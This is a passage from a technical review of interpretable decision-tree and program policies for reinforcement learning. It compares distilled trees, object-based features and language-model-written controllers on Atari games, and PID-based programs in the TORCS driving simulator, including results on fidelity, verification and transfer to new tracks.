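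Such a program may be short and still be too large to verify. A single instruction that sets every pixel above some brightness to white and the rest to black is easy to read, but on a full Atari screen it makes 33,600 comparisons. A verifier has to account for the possible outcomes of all of them, and the hard-to-verify network in Section 1 had only a hundred units. Some evolved programs may avoid this problem because they use very little of the image. Wilson and colleagues found simple but effective strategies among their best players, and a program that mostly repeats one movement would be easy to analyse. For a program that depends on the whole screen, however short, a proof about the closed loop would still need a formula for the next screen's pixels.

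### Trees on a network's own features

A compromise is to keep the part of the oracle that processes the image and replace only the part that chooses the action. The early layers of an Atari network are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors all over the screen, so they can recognise an object wherever it appears. Together they form an encoder, which turns the screens into a shorter list of numbers that a tree can use as features. The rest of the oracle uses the same numbers, so the tree has all the information that the oracle uses to choose an action.

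Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, built trees for the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner using an encoder that reduces four screens to 16 numbers. For each recorded situation, they computed Shapley values, which divide the credit for the network's output among the 16 features, and sorted the situations into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they then picked the situation closest to the border between them and labelled it with the oracle's action. The trees therefore learned from only 36 examples for Ms. Pac-Man, which has 9 actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18.

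Several of the trees scored slightly higher than their oracles, and others slightly lower. A policy's fidelity, meaning how often it agreed with its oracle, predicted its score poorly. In Road Runner, a tree outscored its oracle despite agreeing with it in only 54.7% of situations. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression (which computes a weighted sum for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum) scored poorly despite agreeing with its oracle in 82.9% of situations.

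Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, kept the 16 features but fitted the trees to every situation from 1,000 games of the trained oracle. They tried oracles trained with DQN, PPO and A2C. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees matched the DQN and PPO oracles' returns almost exactly, and in Road Runner they reached 98.9% and 102.7% of them. These results are surprisingly good for plain behaviour cloning, which lacks the corrections that DAgger adds. Memorisation may explain part of them. The game versions used have almost no randomness once play has begun, so many of the 1,000 games may be near repeats, and the scored trees were unpruned, so they could have stored whole games. The trees printed in the paper are cut-down versions of the scored ones, with at most eight leaves each.

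A tree can match its oracle perfectly without using the screen at all. In Ms. Pac-Man, the A2C oracle took the same action in all 173,506 recorded situations, and in Road Runner it took a single action in all 278,159, so each tree had only one leaf. These trees have 100% fidelity and earn the oracle's full return, but Qian and colleagues point out that the results are uninformative.

The trees distilled for the lunar landing task, where the features are eight physical quantities such as height and vertical speed, did worse. They earned 81.8% of the PPO oracle's return, 55.0% of A2C's and 45.6% of DQN's. For DQN, logistic regression agreed with the oracle less often than the tree did (in 73.0% of situations against 78.0%) but earned 198.4% of the oracle's return. So named features don't guarantee a good tree. A trained encoder's features may even be easier for a tree to use, because training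 shapes them so that the network's last step can choose the action from them.

The encoder's features lack meaning. The printed Ms. Pac-Man tree for PPO first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. One path leads to action 7 when feature 13 is above that threshold, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues asked a language model to explain this path in terms of the game, but the explanation only repeated these conditions. The lunar lander tree has a path of the same length that needs no translation. It fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a certain speed and not rotating too far in one direction. Both papers list the features' lack of meaning among their limitations.

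A feature's position in the list and its scale also depend on the particular network and how it was trained. In the earlier paper, the PPO tree for Ms. Pac-Man splits first on feature 12, at a threshold of 14,173. Even someone who worked out what feature 13 responds to could not assume it would respond to the same thing after retraining.

Training the tree on the encoder's 16 features removes most of the tree's benefit for verification. The tree is still a short list of boxes, but they lie in a space of 16 unnamed numbers, while a safety property such as "never move towards a ghost in the next cell" is a condition on positions in the maze. To check the property, one would have to work out which game situations give feature 13 a value above 0.81, which means analysing a convolutional network with 28,224 inputs. A proof over many steps would also require knowing how the 16 numbers change from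 one frame to the next, which the rules of the game don't describe.

Researchers can try to work out what learned features mean after training. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an encoder that divides each Flappy Bird screen into three parts and describes each part with a few numbers. A decoder can turn the numbers back into an image, so they interpreted a number by varying it from its lowest to its highest value, holding the others fixed, and watching how the image changed. One number tracked the vertical distance between the bird and a pillar. Trees built on these features needed far fewer nodes than the trees they were compared with, although a new search method for growing the trees may explain part of the difference.

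Liu, Sun and colleagues also measured how well the features from separate training runs corresponded. They found no evidence that two runs of a standard type of encoder arrive at the same features. Their own design, which separates the objects, was more consistent. But naming a feature by watching images change is only an interpretation. It puts no bound on how far the feature's value can be from the true distance on a given screen, and a proof about the bird hitting the pillar would need that bound.

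## What do tree and program policies for Atari games read?

Most of the trees and programs that play Atari games well take as input a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Bastani and colleagues extracted such information for one game, Pong. Later researchers have obtained it for many games, either by grouping the pixels of the image or by decoding the console's memory.

### Grouping pixels into sprites

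A sprite is a small picture, such as a ball or a spaceship, that the console draws at a chosen position. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) recovered the sprites from the screen by colour. Their algorithm treats the most common colour in a frame as the background. It then starts from any non-background pixel and keeps adding neighbouring pixels of exactly the same colour until none are left. Each group is one sprite. Its lowest, leftmost pixel gives its position, and the change in position since the previous frame gives its velocity.

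This method gives each object its own coordinates, so unlike a weighted sum of pixels, it can tell two moving objects apart. But it identifies a sprite by its exact pattern of pixels, so it treats an object that changes shape as a new object with new features. In Boxing, the moving arms produce so many patterns that the tree has little data on any of them. Demon Attack has sprites of several colours, and the algorithm splits each one into pieces. Even in Breakout, where the sprites are simple, the ball and the paddle have the same colour and merge into a third sprite whenever they touch. The method therefore suits games whose sprites have a single colour and either keep one shape or alternate between a few.

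The oracle was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Sieusahai and Guzdial recorded 25 of its games, one for each starting wait from 0 to 24 steps, and fitted an ordinary axis-aligned tree to them by behaviour cloning. They measured fidelity on five further games with waits of 25 to 29 steps. They repeated the experiment with sticky actions, where the game ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats the previous action. In that version, the tree also received the last action as a feature.

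| Game | Fidelity without sticky actions | Fidelity with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Q*bert | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Seaquest | 99.0% | 72.6% |
| Breakout | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Gopher | 98.1% | 83.4% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Atlantis | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 66.9% |
| Star Gunner | 95.0% | 82.4% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 83.6% |
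| Demon Attack (complex sprites) | 67.8% | 64.6% |
| Boxing (complex sprites) | 58.0% | 76.2% |

Across the eleven games with simple sprites, average fidelity falls from 97% to 84% when actions are sticky. The lower figure is probably the better estimate, because without sticky actions the test games differ from the training games only in the length of the initial wait, and many may be near repeats. For Boxing, Sieusahai and Guzdial also blame the lack of features describing objects' relative positions.

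They don't report the size of the trees or how well the trees score when they play the games. The experiment shows that sprite positions are enough to predict most of the oracle's actions, but a behaviour-cloned tree could still drift from the oracle's behaviour when it plays by itself.

Sieusahai and Guzdial also tested whether the oracle depends on the same sprites as the model that imitates it. Using a group of 100 trees, they selected the 10% of sprites with the most influence on the prediction and replaced their values with values from other recorded states, choosing the replacement that most disturbed the prediction. The oracle changed its action in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man. They did not compare this with replacing arbitrary sprites, so part of the effect may come from the frames looking unusual.

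### Reading positions from the console's memory

An Atari 2600 game has to keep track of its objects in the console's working memory, which is only 128 bytes. Researchers play the games in an emulator, software that imitates the console, so they can read these bytes directly. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) turned the bytes into a list of objects for 44 games. Each entry gives the object's type, horizontal and vertical position, width, height and colour.

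The raw bytes are hard to use because each game encodes information differently. A single byte may combine an object's type with its orientation. In River Raid, some positions are stored as a grid cell plus an offset, and in Kangaroo, the player's height is stored as a category instead of a number of pixels. To work out the encodings, Delfosse and colleagues (2023) had agents play each game while a colour filter tracked the objects on the screen, and then checked which bytes changed together with which positions. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched how the screen changed.

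OCAtari's second method, the colour filter, resembles the sprite grouping of Sieusahai and Guzdial but uses colours and screen regions that a person specified for each game. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the scores are both orange, so the filter separates them by position. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster, so OCAtari recommends it for training agents.

To check the decoding, they compared the two methods over 500 frames per game and counted an object as a match if its two positions were within 5 pixels of each other. The F1 score averaged 94% across seven games, ranging from 87% in Ms. Pac-Man to 99% in Tennis. (F1 combines the share of decoded objects that the filter also finds with the share of the filter's objects that the decoding finds.)

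In some of these disagreements, the memory is right and the screen is incomplete. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, and objects in Fishing Derby can cover one another, but their positions stay in memory. A policy that uses the memory can therefore still get an object's position while the object is invisible. With a camera, the perception module would have to infer the position from earlier frames or estimate it some other way.

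OCAtari's list is close to the true state for the objects it covers, but it leaves out most of the fixed scenery. For example, the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man aren't in the console's working memory, so OCAtari can't decode them from it. The velocity it gives for an object is only the change in position between consecutive frames.

OCAtari gives a tree the object positions that a nearly perfect perception module would extract from the image. It reads them from the game's internal state, so it does not solve the perception bottleneck.

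### Oblique trees on object positions

Kohler and colleagues (2024) used OCAtari for the trees with oblique tests from Section 1. Their method, INTERPRETER, gives the tree the coordinates of every object in the current and previous frames. The oracles were PPO networks, apparently trained on the same object lists, so the tree and the oracle should have had the same information. In each run, they did ten rounds of imitation with 10,000 steps per round and kept the tree that played best. The games had sticky actions.

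With up to 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their oracles on six of eight games. Sixteen nodes were enough on Asterix and Space Invaders, as on Pong. Each oracle was a network given the same features as the tree, so the results don't show how either would compare with a network that receives the screen.

The trees needed oblique tests. When Kohler and colleagues (2024) allowed only axis-aligned tests, no tree came close to its oracle, even with many nodes. VIPER's axis-aligned Pong tree did win every rally, but it had 769 nodes and received the ball's velocity as a feature. INTERPRETER's trees received only positions, so an axis-aligned one had to approximate velocity with a staircase of tests.

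Testing differences between features also makes the input much longer. An early version of Seaquest's list had 172 features, which have 14,706 pairwise differences. Many features never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong or the ladders in Kangaroo. Removing the constant ones left Seaquest with 54 features and 1,431 differences. Scores improved substantially, partly because runs with the full list had run out of memory in Kangaroo, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and Kohler and colleagues (2024) had recorded the score of random play for them.

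If the ladders' positions are removed from the features because they are constant, the tree can still build them into its thresholds, but those thresholds will be wrong if a later level moves the ladders.

Weighting the training states as VIPER does gave no advantage over plain DAgger on standard Pong (Section 2). Kohler and colleagues (2024) offer several possible reasons. Their PPO oracles supplied no Q-values for the weights. They also used trees with oblique tests and limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

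Tennis was the clearest failure, since no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the oracle. The players change ends during the match, and the agent needs a different strategy at each end. Kohler and colleagues (2024) trained two trees of 32 nodes, one for each end, and added a test of which player is higher on the screen. The combination outscored single trees of 32 and 64 nodes. It is also a tree, with about 65 nodes, so CART missed a better tree of nearly the same size as its largest. CART chooses one test at a time, so it can easily pass over a test whose benefit appears only further down the tree.

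Some of the oblique tests are also hard to interpret. Subtracting the ball's height from the paddle's gives a distance, but one of the printed Pong tests subtracts the ball's height from its own horizontal position. The printed Seaquest program compares a shark's height with the earlier horizontal position of a submarine. These tests may separate the training data well, but they don't measure anything a player would think about.

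### Giving the tree distances and speeds

Another way to avoid approximating a diagonal boundary with many axis-aligned tests is to calculate the relations between objects in advance. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) does this in agents called SCoBots. The agent applies a fixed set of functions to OCAtari's objects to calculate features such as the distance between two objects along each axis, the speed of an object, and the point where one object's path will pass another. PPO trains a small network on these features, and VIPER distils the network into a tree. An axis-aligned test on "vertical distance from paddle to ball" makes the same comparison as one of INTERPRETER's oblique tests.

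In the guided version, a person also removes features that seem irrelevant and, in some games, adds rewards. These are the average scores on nine games with sticky actions:

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | PPO on images | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
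| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues (2024) conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as networks that receive images. The scores in the table broadly support this, but the comparison has several weaknesses. It is unclear whether the SCoBots scores belong to the trees or to the networks before distillation, and there are no figures for the size of the trees. In Kangaroo and Skiing, the guided agents trained with extra rewards that the image networks didn't get. In Tennis, they scored exactly zero in every run, which may mean that neither player won a point.

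The image networks were also weak baselines in some games. The same kind of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix on an older version of the games without sticky actions, many times its scores in the table. There are no SCoBots results for that version.

Delfosse and colleagues (2024) removed the relation functions, leaving the agents with only the properties of individual objects. The trees got worse on six of the nine games, while the networks got noticeably worse on only one, Seaquest. A network can calculate a distance from two positions in its first layer, but an axis-aligned tree can only compare one feature at a time with a threshold. This agrees with the INTERPRETER result. Positions are enough for a network, but a small tree also needs the differences between them, either as features or through oblique tests.

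In some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, even distances are not enough, because the player moves through a maze and the object list doesn't include its walls. A ghost a few pixels away can be harmless if a wall separates it from her. A tree could learn one fixed maze through thresholds on her coordinates, but this would take many nodes and wouldn't carry over to another maze. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) suggest representations that would work with a path-finding algorithm such as A*, which could compute the length of the route between two points. The tree would then depend on a more complex module than an object detector.

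### The agents that followed the wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues (2024) inspected an unguided SCoBots tree for Pong and found that it chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a short delay, so an agent that stays level with the opponent is almost always level with the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

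One test of whether agents depended on the opponent used a modified game in which the opponent was invisible but still played. The scores of the SCoBots agents and of ordinary networks trained on images, including several DQN agents, fell to about the level of random play. This test alone could be misleading, because a missing object is an unusual input and might confuse an agent for other reasons. But agents also did worse in a second version, where the opponent stays visible and stops moving after it returns the ball.

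Common explanation tools had not revealed the problem. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision, marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. They did not show that one of these objects could substitute for another.

Delfosse and colleagues (2024) fixed this by removing the opponent from the object list and retraining the agent. The new agent scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. Rewarding the agent for staying level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent.

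The INTERPRETER trees had a milder form of the same fault. The printed Pong program, which scores 15.5, uses the opponent's height in one of its six conditions. Kohler and colleagues (2024) replaced it with the ball's height, a single code change that required no retraining. The edited program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer lost points when the opponent stood still.

VIPER's Pong tree can't have this fault, because Bastani and colleagues left the opponent's paddle out of its features. Its oracle, a DQN trained on the screen, may well have had the fault. Leaving out a feature can therefore make a tree more robust than the network it imitates.

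A proof might not have caught the problem. In normal Pong, the opponent follows the ball, so a verifier with a correct model of the game could prove that a tree that follows the opponent never misses. That proof would fail for any opponent that behaves differently. In this case, someone had to read the tree to notice that the policy relied on a coincidence.

### Programs written by language models

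In 2026, two groups had language models write Atari policies directly as Python code. Both used OCAtari's objects as input. This approach needs no neural oracle. The language model writes a program, the program plays the game, and the model revises it based on the results.

In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (March 2026), Nie, Daull and colleagues tested this on eight games. Claude Sonnet 3.5 started from a code skeleton written by people. For Pong, the skeleton had one function to predict the ball's path and another to choose the paddle's movement, which was random at first. The model then revised the code 20 times, or 30 times for some of the other games. After each trial it received the score and a prepared hint, such as advice to improve the paddle's position.

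The main comparison was between showing the model a single step of play before each revision and showing it between 25 and 400 steps. The longer records produced better programs in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while single steps produced better ones in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. Some of the programs developed tactics. One Breakout program began to aim the ball at gaps in the wall and at the more valuable bricks, even though the rows of bricks were labelled with unexplained abbreviations.

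In *Code to Control* (September 2026), Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues gave the language model less to start from. It received a description of the object list, the available actions and some general advice, and wrote the whole controller. After each episode, it received a record of the play and wrote a new version, up to 20 in all. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the Atari games.

In Pong, one of the early programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stayed still when it was within 8 pixels. It scored −8 because the paddle kept arriving late. The next version aimed at where the ball would be five steps later and reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels, and it scored +18. Written as a tree, with heights measured from the bottom of the screen, it is:

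```
gap = ball height + 5 × (ball's vertical speed) − paddle height

Is gap greater than 4?
    yes → up
    no  → Is gap less than −4?
              yes → down
              no  → stay still
```

This is the whole policy, apart from a rule to stay still when the ball or paddle is missing from the list. It has five nodes and uses three features. Compared with the three-node tree in Section 1, it adds the ball's speed and a zone in which the paddle doesn't move. None of its features describe the opponent, so it can't make the mistake of following the other paddle.

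Finding this program took 7 calls to the model and 25,312 steps of play. Three other methods that use language models scored −17 or worse on Pong, including one in which the model chose every action. On all six games, the programs outscored PPO agents trained for 100,000 steps. Compared with PPO agents trained for 20 million steps, the programs scored higher in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but lower in Pong, Breakout and Freeway.

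These scores somewhat overstate how well the programs play, because each is the median over three runs of the best single episode in a run. The revisions were erratic. 72% of the episodes scored below the best one so far, and the best program typically appeared around the fifth episode. The model also had knowledge from outside the few episodes played. Its instructions told it to act on where objects are going, which is the change that fixed the Pong program, and a language model has probably read a lot about Pong.

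The tolerance of 4 pixels is narrower than the 5 pixels within which OCAtari counts its two methods as agreeing. A program this precise could lose points or need different constants if its positions came from a less exact source. Ahmed and colleagues list as a limitation that their method depends on structured input and does not learn from pixels.

Flappy Bird was used to test how well programs cope with changes to the game. The three best controllers survived without modification when gravity was stronger, when it increased mid-game, when the air had drag, and when the gaps between the pipes were narrower. In some of the other variants, refitting the program's constants was enough, but when gravity pointed upwards the program needed a different structure.

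The Flappy Bird program is also harder to verify than the Pong program because it loops over a list of pipes, sorts them, and searches for pairs that form a gap. Only a few pipes fit on the screen, so a verifier could in principle expand the program into a tree that covers every case, but that tree would be much larger than one would expect from the length of the code.

### Separating the features from the policy

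The policies differ in input, size and measure of success:

| Source | Policy | Input | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | axis-aligned tree, Pong | eight quantities extracted from the image | 769 nodes | score of 21 |
| Sieusahai and Guzdial | axis-aligned trees, 13 games | sprites grouped by colour | not reported | fidelity of 58% to 99.9% without sticky actions |
| Kohler and colleagues (2024) | oblique trees, 8 games | OCAtari positions in two frames | up to 64 nodes | level with the oracle or better on 6 games |
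| Delfosse and colleagues (2024) | axis-aligned trees, 9 games | OCAtari objects and relations | not reported | about 17 in Pong |
| Nie and colleagues | Python programs, 8 games | OCAtari objects | a few functions | median of 44% on a scale from random play to human |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Python programs, 6 games | OCAtari objects | two tests in Pong | best episode of 18 in Pong |

We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the success comes from the features, because every policy in the table has them. Comparisons that change only one of the two parts are more useful.

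Delfosse and colleagues (2023) kept a neural policy but replaced the image with a list of object positions. In eight games, they trained PPO networks on the positions from the last two frames, and these networks did at least as well as PPO networks trained on the screen. They would do worse in a game like Ms. Pac-Man if the list left out something essential.

Nie and colleagues compared three kinds of policy that all received OCAtari's objects as input. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100, the median score across their games was 108 for PPO networks, 72 for DQN networks and 44 for Python programs. The programs' scores varied widely, with the middle half running from 3 to 100. The programs took a median of 8 minutes to reach their best score, compared with 219 minutes for PPO and 292 for DQN. The networks had little tuning, so more tuning could widen the gap in scores, while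 a newer language model might narrow it.

The INTERPRETER trees lost much less, since most of them matched a network that read the same objects. However, they were trained to imitate an oracle, while the language model had to find a strategy from the game's rewards.

The features make a small policy possible because they replace thousands of pixel tests with a few comparisons. The tree or program generally doesn't raise the score and sometimes lowers it, but it lets people find and correct faults. In Seaquest, for example, the manual tells the player to rescue divers, but the game gives no reward for collecting them, so the agents learned to shoot enemies instead. Kohler and colleagues (2024) added a rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine to the surface when it has a diver on board. The share of games in which the agent rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

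The other possible benefit, being able to prove that a policy behaves correctly, is largely untested on these games. Of the researchers in the table, only Bastani and colleagues tried to verify their policy. The five-node Pong program would be easier to verify than most because it divides all possible inputs into only three regions, but proving that it never misses the ball would still require a model of the ball's motion.

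## What do tree and program policies in driving simulators read?

Tree and program policies for simulated driving generally read the car's position, angle and speed as numbers, even when the simulator also offers a camera view. The simulator already stores these numbers and can pass them directly to the policy, whereas a real car has to work out its place on the road from cameras and other sensors.

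### Searching for a program that races

TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) can give a controller readings from up to 89 sensors and, optionally, the 3D view from a chosen camera. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used 29 of the sensors and no camera. They chose the practice mode, which leaves out pit stops and other race strategy, and their policies controlled only the accelerator and the steering.

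They built their programs from PID controllers, a standard tool for keeping a measured quantity near a target. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that the controller adds together. In a car's cruise control, for example, the proportional term presses the accelerator harder the further the speed is below the target. The integral term accumulates recent errors, so it increases the pressure if the car stays too slow on a long hill. The derivative term responds to how fast the speed is changing, and reduces the pressure when the car is already speeding up.

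A human-written template, called a sketch, limits what the programs can look like. A program is either a PID controller or a statement of the form "if this condition holds, run one smaller program, else run another". Each condition compares a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings with zero, or combines several such comparisons. Each program is therefore an oblique decision tree with a PID controller in each leaf. The search has to find the conditions, the sensors and all the constants.

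The search method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), looks for the program whose actions are closest to those of a neural oracle:

```
train a neural oracle by reinforcement learning
inputs ← sensor readings from a lap driven by the oracle
program ← the best driver among several rough imitations of the oracle
repeat:
    drive a lap with the program and add its readings to inputs
    list programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first
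    tune each one's constants to match the oracle's actions on inputs
    keep the closest match
until the reward stops improving
```

Like DAgger, NDPS collects new data while the student drives. When Verma and colleagues removed this step, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish the race. It also failed without the sketch. Without the oracle, it found a program for the easier of two tracks, but its laps took more than twice as long as the NDPS program's.

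### An acceleration program with two inputs

One of the published programs controls the accelerator. Slightly rearranged, it is:

```
if −0.001 < track position < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 × (target − engine speed)
             +  0.01 × (sum of target − engine speed over five readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
```

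This program uses only two of the 29 sensors, track position and engine speed, so it has no information about the next bend. Track position is the car's distance to the left or right of the centre line, on a scale from about −1 to 1. Engine speed is on a scale from 0 to 1.

The condition makes little difference. It holds only in a band that covers a thousandth of the position scale. If the scale runs from one edge of the track to the other, the band is one centimetre wide on a ten-metre-wide track, and no ordinary camera system could reliably tell whether a racing car is inside it. A wrong answer would hardly matter, because changing the target from 0.44 to 0.40 lowers the acceleration command by only about 0.16. The program is therefore close to a single PID controller that holds the engine speed steady.

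The lap times support this reading. On the easier track, the NDPS program took 61.56 seconds per lap, and a program without any conditions took 61.60, so nearly all of the program's speed there came from the sensors and the PID form rather than the tree structure. On the harder track, Aalborg, the conditions cut the lap time by about six seconds out of 165.

The oracle network was faster on both tracks, with laps of 54.27 seconds on the easier one and 1 minute 50 seconds on Aalborg, where the program took 2 minutes 39. But the program drove more smoothly, and the standard deviation of its steering commands was about a quarter of the network's. It also coped much better with faulty sensors. When Verma and colleagues blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors with a probability of 50%, the network crashed within 71 metres on both tracks, while the program drove 1,976 metres on one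 and 1,477 on the other.

The programs completed all four tracks that neither policy had trained on, and the networks crashed on all four. This result became a common argument for programmatic policies, because a short program seems to learn how to drive rather than learning one particular track, as a network does.

Verma and colleagues also proved two properties of the acceleration program. First, if the last few changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. The proportional and derivative terms can together change the command by at most (3.97 + 48.79) × 0.006, or about 0.32, and a switch between the two targets adds about 0.16. Second, the command stays between −54.53 and 53.03. They concede that these limits aren't very useful in TORCS, because the simulator clips commands to a fixed range anyway.

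Neither proof shows that the car stays on the track, because neither includes a model of how the car responds to the commands. Verma and colleagues used only symbolic inputs in their experiments and described perceptual inputs as a natural next step.

### PROPEL starts from a car that doesn't crash

NDPS imitates a fixed oracle, so it inherits the oracle's faults. The oracle may also drive in a way that no short program can reproduce. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addressed both problems with PROPEL, which improves the program and the network together.

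PROPEL starts with a program π and adds a neural correction f, so that the combined policy is

h(s) = π(s) + λ f(s),

where λ is a small number that keeps the correction modest. Reinforcement learning trains the correction while the program stays fixed. PROPEL then fits a new program to the combined policy by DAgger-style imitation, discards the correction and begins again from the new program. The oracle therefore never moves far from something a program can express. The student can also be a regression tree, which has a number in each leaf instead of a named action.

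In the main experiments, the starting program was a simple hand-written PID controller. It was very slow, at more than five minutes a lap on the first track, but it never crashed. Each entry below gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs, followed by the share of runs that crashed:

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written start | 313, 0% | 323, 0% | 244, 0% | 340, 0% | 403, 0% |
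| Neural network | 79, 24% | 90, 28% | 101, 40% | crash, 68% | crash, 92% |
| NDPS program | 108, 24% | 127, 28% | 163, 40% | crash, 68% | crash, 92% |
| VIPER tree | 84, 24% | 88, 28% | 111, 40% | crash, 68% | crash, 92% |
| PROPEL program | 94, 4% | 119, 4% | 147, 12% | 125, 16% | 257, 16% |
| PROPEL tree | 78, 4% | 79, 4% | 110, 16% | 119, 24% | 236, 36% |

(These times aren't comparable with the 2018 ones. Verma and colleagues (2019) took the best of three laps in each run and counted a crash as an infinite time.)

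The NDPS programs and VIPER trees crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated. PROPEL did much better, but much of the improvement came from its starting program. When Verma and colleagues (2019) started it from trained networks instead, it also failed on several tracks. The trees were faster than the programs on every track. They transferred to new tracks less well than the programs but better than the networks.

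Transfer was also less impressive than in 2018. Training on one of the five tracks and testing on another gives 20 pairs. At least half of the PROPEL programs finished a lap in 10 of these pairs. At least half of the networks did so in 2, and in those they were faster than the programs. Eight of the networks' 18 failures involved training on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, and most of the networks trained on those tracks couldn't complete them either.

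The solver Z3 proved a smoothness property of a PROPEL program in 0.49 seconds. Like the 2018 proofs, this proof concerned the program's commands, and nobody proved that the car would stay on the road.

### Does the program form deserve the credit?

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (June 2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for the 2018 result. The programs drove more slowly than the networks, and a slower car is more likely to make it around an unfamiliar sharp bend.

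To test this, they trained new networks with a more cautious reward. The reward at each moment was

β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and the cautious version used β = 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the track, the formula reduces to V(β − |d|). With β = 1, driving faster earns more reward whenever d is less than 1. With β = 0.5, it pays only when d is less than 0.5, and beyond that distance extra speed costs reward. The network therefore has a reason to slow down when it can't stay near the centre.

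The networks still received all 29 sensors. The table gives average lap times, and the percentages are the share of the cautious networks that transferred:

| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48, 76% |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54, 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
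| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13, 100% |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46, 100% |

A single change to the reward was enough to make a network transfer to new tracks. On Ruudskogen, the cautious networks were more than half a minute faster than the program.

The experiment doesn't show that the two kinds of policy are equally reliable. Only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. The percentages exclude the networks that failed, so the perfect record on the last two tracks comes from four networks. But the programs' perfect record comes from three training runs, and NDPS programs crashed often in the larger 2019 comparison.

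Speed does not fully explain the failures on new tracks either. The cautious networks were slower than the program on G-Track-1, yet about a quarter of them failed on G-Track-2 and nearly a third failed on E-Road. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that programs would also stop transferring if the search optimised them better for their training track. If they are right, the program form helped in 2018 partly because it prevented the search from optimising speed too well.

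Two other benchmarks help separate the effect of a policy's form from the effect of its inputs. In one of them, Karel, a simulated robot moves around a grid. Earlier programs received only a few facts about the cells next to the robot, such as whether the cell in front was clear, while one of the networks they were compared with received the whole grid. That network learned some of the tasks on small grids but scored essentially zero on all five when the grid grew to 100 by 100 cells. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, simple network the same local facts as the programs, plus its own last action. It scored perfectly on four of the five tasks on the large grid, while the programs did so on only two.

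Sparse inputs alone were not enough. Another network, with a more complicated memory, also received only the local facts and did poorly even on several of the small grids. But unlike a network that receives the whole grid, a program limited to four facts can't pick up coincidences that don't hold on a larger grid.

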